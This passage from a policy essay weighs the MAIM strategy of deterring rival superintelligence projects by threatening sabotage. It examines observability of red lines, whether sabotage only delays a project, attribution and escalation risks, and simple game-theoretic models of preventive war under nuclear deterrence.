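MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that developers approach this line gradually. A model trained to write better software also gets better at AI research, and engineers hand over a little more work with each new version. Even the developers can't predict exactly what their next model will do. A foreign spy would have to work out how much of a laboratory's research still depended on people, perhaps only from engineers' emails. Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), and worries that a sudden advance could take rivals by surprise. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage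 of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack, by contrast, is unmistakable.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, so the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond. Under MAIM, the defender may also be unsure whether anything has happened.

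Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with MIRI about how long a recursion would take. They say most projections put it at months to years, while MIRI thinks it might produce a decisive advantage before anyone could react. Spies have a reasonable chance of acting in time if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, but if a recursion takes weeks, sabotage would come too late, and so would an inspection.

The threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but MIRI considers this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't see, and it can't see the violation until its inspectors have access. It could instead threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be closer to blackmail than to deterrence.

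MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can see these activities more easily. Drawing the line there would also prevent, or at least delay, many useful applications of AI.

### Stopping a project or delaying it

Sabotage also has to work. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the government that gets it first, and a sabotaged project costs that government 10. If s is the chance that sabotage stops the project, racing is a bad bet only when:

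s × 10 > (1 − s) × 100

Deterrence requires the probability that sabotage stops an attempt, s, to be above 0.91. Even if s were 0.91, a government that made five independent attempts would have a 38 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Sanctions or wider attacks that increased the government's loss when it fails from 10 to 100 would lower the required s to 0.5. But they would punish the country as well as disable its project, which is much more likely to start a war.

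RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman made the same point without the numbers, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. The researchers argue that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well go ahead with the project. Iklé had seen the same weakness in arms treaties, where a state caught cheating ends up roughly where it would have been if it hadn't cheated.

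There is little evidence that sabotage can do more than delay a project. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. A few exercises are weak evidence, but the result is plausible because developers keep copies of their work and can restart.

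A developer that expected attacks could make sabotage harder still by spreading its training over many sites or moving some of it underground. Delaney replies that computing is very concentrated today and that moving it would take time, perhaps enough for the rival to catch up. This advantage for the saboteur will probably shrink. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects a deterrence regime to be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. The smaller projects that satellites would miss would also escape sabotage, because attackers wouldn't know where they were.

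Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway. They think sabotage would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and because its refusal to talk would show other states what it intended. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow a race, but a weaker argument that it could prevent one.

### Attribution and escalation

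Sabotage is often deniable, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI may make it impossible to identify an attacker with confidence. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because a developer that expects sabotage will hesitate no matter who is behind it.

Escalating responses work only if the victim can tell that it was attacked, and by whom. A mild attack is meant as a warning that the rival has gone too far and should expect worse. But a laboratory whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame a software bug, or the wrong country. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American data centres, since it can't compete in AI. If Washington blamed Beijing for a Russian attack, it might retaliate against a government that had been keeping its side of the bargain.

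Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports their claim that states will use force to stop a dangerous technology, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, or would trust its intelligence enough to start a war based on it. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

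Defenders of MAIM reply that a race for superintelligence would be dangerous with or without it. *Against racing to AGI* agrees that the risk of escalation rises in both cases. Without a common understanding, governments might attack earlier and on worse information, so talks about red lines would help, especially if each government could check what the other told it.

More fundamentally, Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires both to stay ready to strike first. It also requires them to leave their data centres exposed to attack. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should favour data centres far from cities and military bases, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was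 similarly meant to keep each superpower vulnerable to the other's missiles, by limiting missile defences. But criminals and terrorists can also exploit weak cybersecurity, and *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to keep dangerous AI away from them too.

Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, stay roughly level and make their societies harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want AI industries that can survive an attack, so that nobody gains much by striking first. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) But that ability to survive an attack would also protect a state that was secretly racing ahead.

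### Fighting before it is too late

A state that expects to fall permanently behind may prefer to fight while it still can. Fearon called this a commitment problem, and a numerical example shows why promises don't solve it.

Suppose two states share influence worth 10 a year. Each values next year's payoff at nine-tenths of this year's, as in the repeated game, so having all of it for ever is worth 100. The winner of a war would get all the influence, and the war would cost each side 15. Today each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to either side.

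One state, the leader, is about to complete an AI project that will cut the other's chance of winning a war to 10 per cent within a year. War would then be worth 10 − 15 = −5 to the weaker state, so it wouldn't fight, and the leader could take everything.

The leader could promise to keep sharing equally, which would be worth 50 to each side, much better than a war. But nothing would stop the leader from breaking the promise after the project succeeds, and the weaker state knows it. The weaker state can count only on what it receives this year. Even if the leader handed over all 10, that is less than the 35 the weaker state expects from a war, so it attacks.

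A limit that slows the project changes the result. If the weaker state's chance of winning falls only to 45 per cent, war next year will still be worth 30 to it, so the leader will have to keep offering it at least that much. That is worth 27 today, so the most the leader can credibly offer is 10 + 27 = 37, just enough to prevent a war.

| Weaker state's chance of winning next year | Most the leader can credibly offer today | Value of fighting today |
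|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 41.5 | 35 |
| 45 per cent | 37 | 35 |
| 30 per cent | 23.5 | 35 |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 35 |

The leader doesn't have to stop altogether. If the weaker state's chance kept falling by five percentage points a year, it would reach 10 per cent after eight years without a war, provided the leader gave up a large share of the benefits in the meantime, starting with a transfer of at least 8 of the 10. In this example, the speed of the shift causes the war.

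Verification matters because the weaker state may not know whether the leader has a secret project. Suppose the leader shares equally, so that peace is worth 50 to the weaker state if there is no secret project. If there is one, peace gives the weaker state 5 this year and nothing afterwards. It will then attack if it thinks the chance of a secret project is more than one in three. If it puts the chance at 40 per cent, it will start a war that is probably a mistake. If an inspection that would detect a real project 80 per cent of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 12 per cent, and peace becomes the better choice.

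But if the inspectors find a project, they confirm the weaker state's fears and may make the war come sooner. Inspection prevents this war only if the leading state is keeping to a limit or can return to one before the weaker state attacks.

### What nuclear weapons change

The example is too pessimistic about countries with nuclear weapons. If each side would lose more than 40 in a war instead of 15, as it surely would in a nuclear war, the weaker state would rather submit than fight. The prospect of such losses also makes sabotage tempting, because it might stop the project with smaller losses.

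Fearon argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear weapons may also limit the shift in power. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and disable almost all its weapons at once, in an operation it could never rehearse. Better computers don't supply missing information, such as where submarines are or what a commander has decided by tossing a coin. If the attacker's missile defences improved greatly, the nuclear power would look for other ways to deliver its weapons. Fearon therefore expects even a state with far better AI to have little hope of conquering a nuclear power, or of coercing it over its most important interests.

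Even if he is right, war may still break out, because leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in the same collection. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless would have the same reason to attack as one that was right. The country ahead in AI might also strike first, to protect its advantage. Burdette and Demelash consider both motives in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

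### The case for keeping a lead

Many Americans would rather stay ahead than depend on a treaty or sabotage. They think somebody will build very powerful AI and that a democracy is less likely to abuse it. A country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful and can negotiate from strength. It may also be able to keep its lead. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's view that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

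Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, gives a different reason for speed: she thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before advanced AI arrives, when governments are most likely to misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, replies that competition already makes companies careless about safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but states racing for a decisive advantage usually have reasons to hide what they are doing.

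The strategy assumes that the rival will put up with being behind, and China might. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies do the pioneering work, copy the results and put them to better use. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which widespread use matters as much as having the best model. But if China can copy American advances quickly, the lead won't last long enough to give the United States much extra time. If it can't, perhaps because it has too few chips, it has more reason to sabotage American projects.

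The country leading in AI could try to reassure its rival. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a system without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits. China would also need to inspect the systems to believe that the limits were in place, so even a strategy meant to avoid an agreement would need verification to be safe.

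### Which of these outcomes are traps

Whether the AI race is a trap that every party dislikes but none can escape on its own depends on what governments believe. A RAND model treats each state's decision to speed up as a choice between the gain it expects from being first and the danger it sees in developing AI quickly. If both governments think the danger is greater, they are in an assurance game, and verification could help them out of the trap. If one thinks the gain is worth the danger, it is racing by choice, which fits Trump's public remarks better. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that build up as AI advances, which could give governments with little interest in cooperation a reason to want it later.

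A country that is behind may prefer a standoff based on sabotage to an open race, because the standoff holds the leader back. The leader would dislike it but could not end it alone. Both would be trapped if they preferred a verified limit but neither would admit inspectors while the other was preparing attacks. This is a real danger, because a map of a country's data centres is useful to both inspectors and saboteurs. Delaney is more hopeful and thinks both sides would want better verification, since each would otherwise worry that the other was secretly breaking out of the standoff.

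Preventive war traps two states in an outcome that is worse for both than a deal. In the example, war destroys 30 of the 100 they could have shared, and both would have preferred almost any roughly even split.

A permanent advantage for one side would trap only the losers, but more completely than any other kind of lock-in. A country that fell behind in steel or shipbuilding could catch up within a few decades, but a state with a large enough lead in AI might use it to hold back its rivals' AI projects. The losers would have nothing to offer that the winner could not take. By Fearon's argument, a nuclear power would probably keep its territory and government even then, though it might remain poorer and weaker while the lead lasted. Delaney adds that the winner might leave it alone if subduing it cost more than trading with it, though the winner would make that decision.
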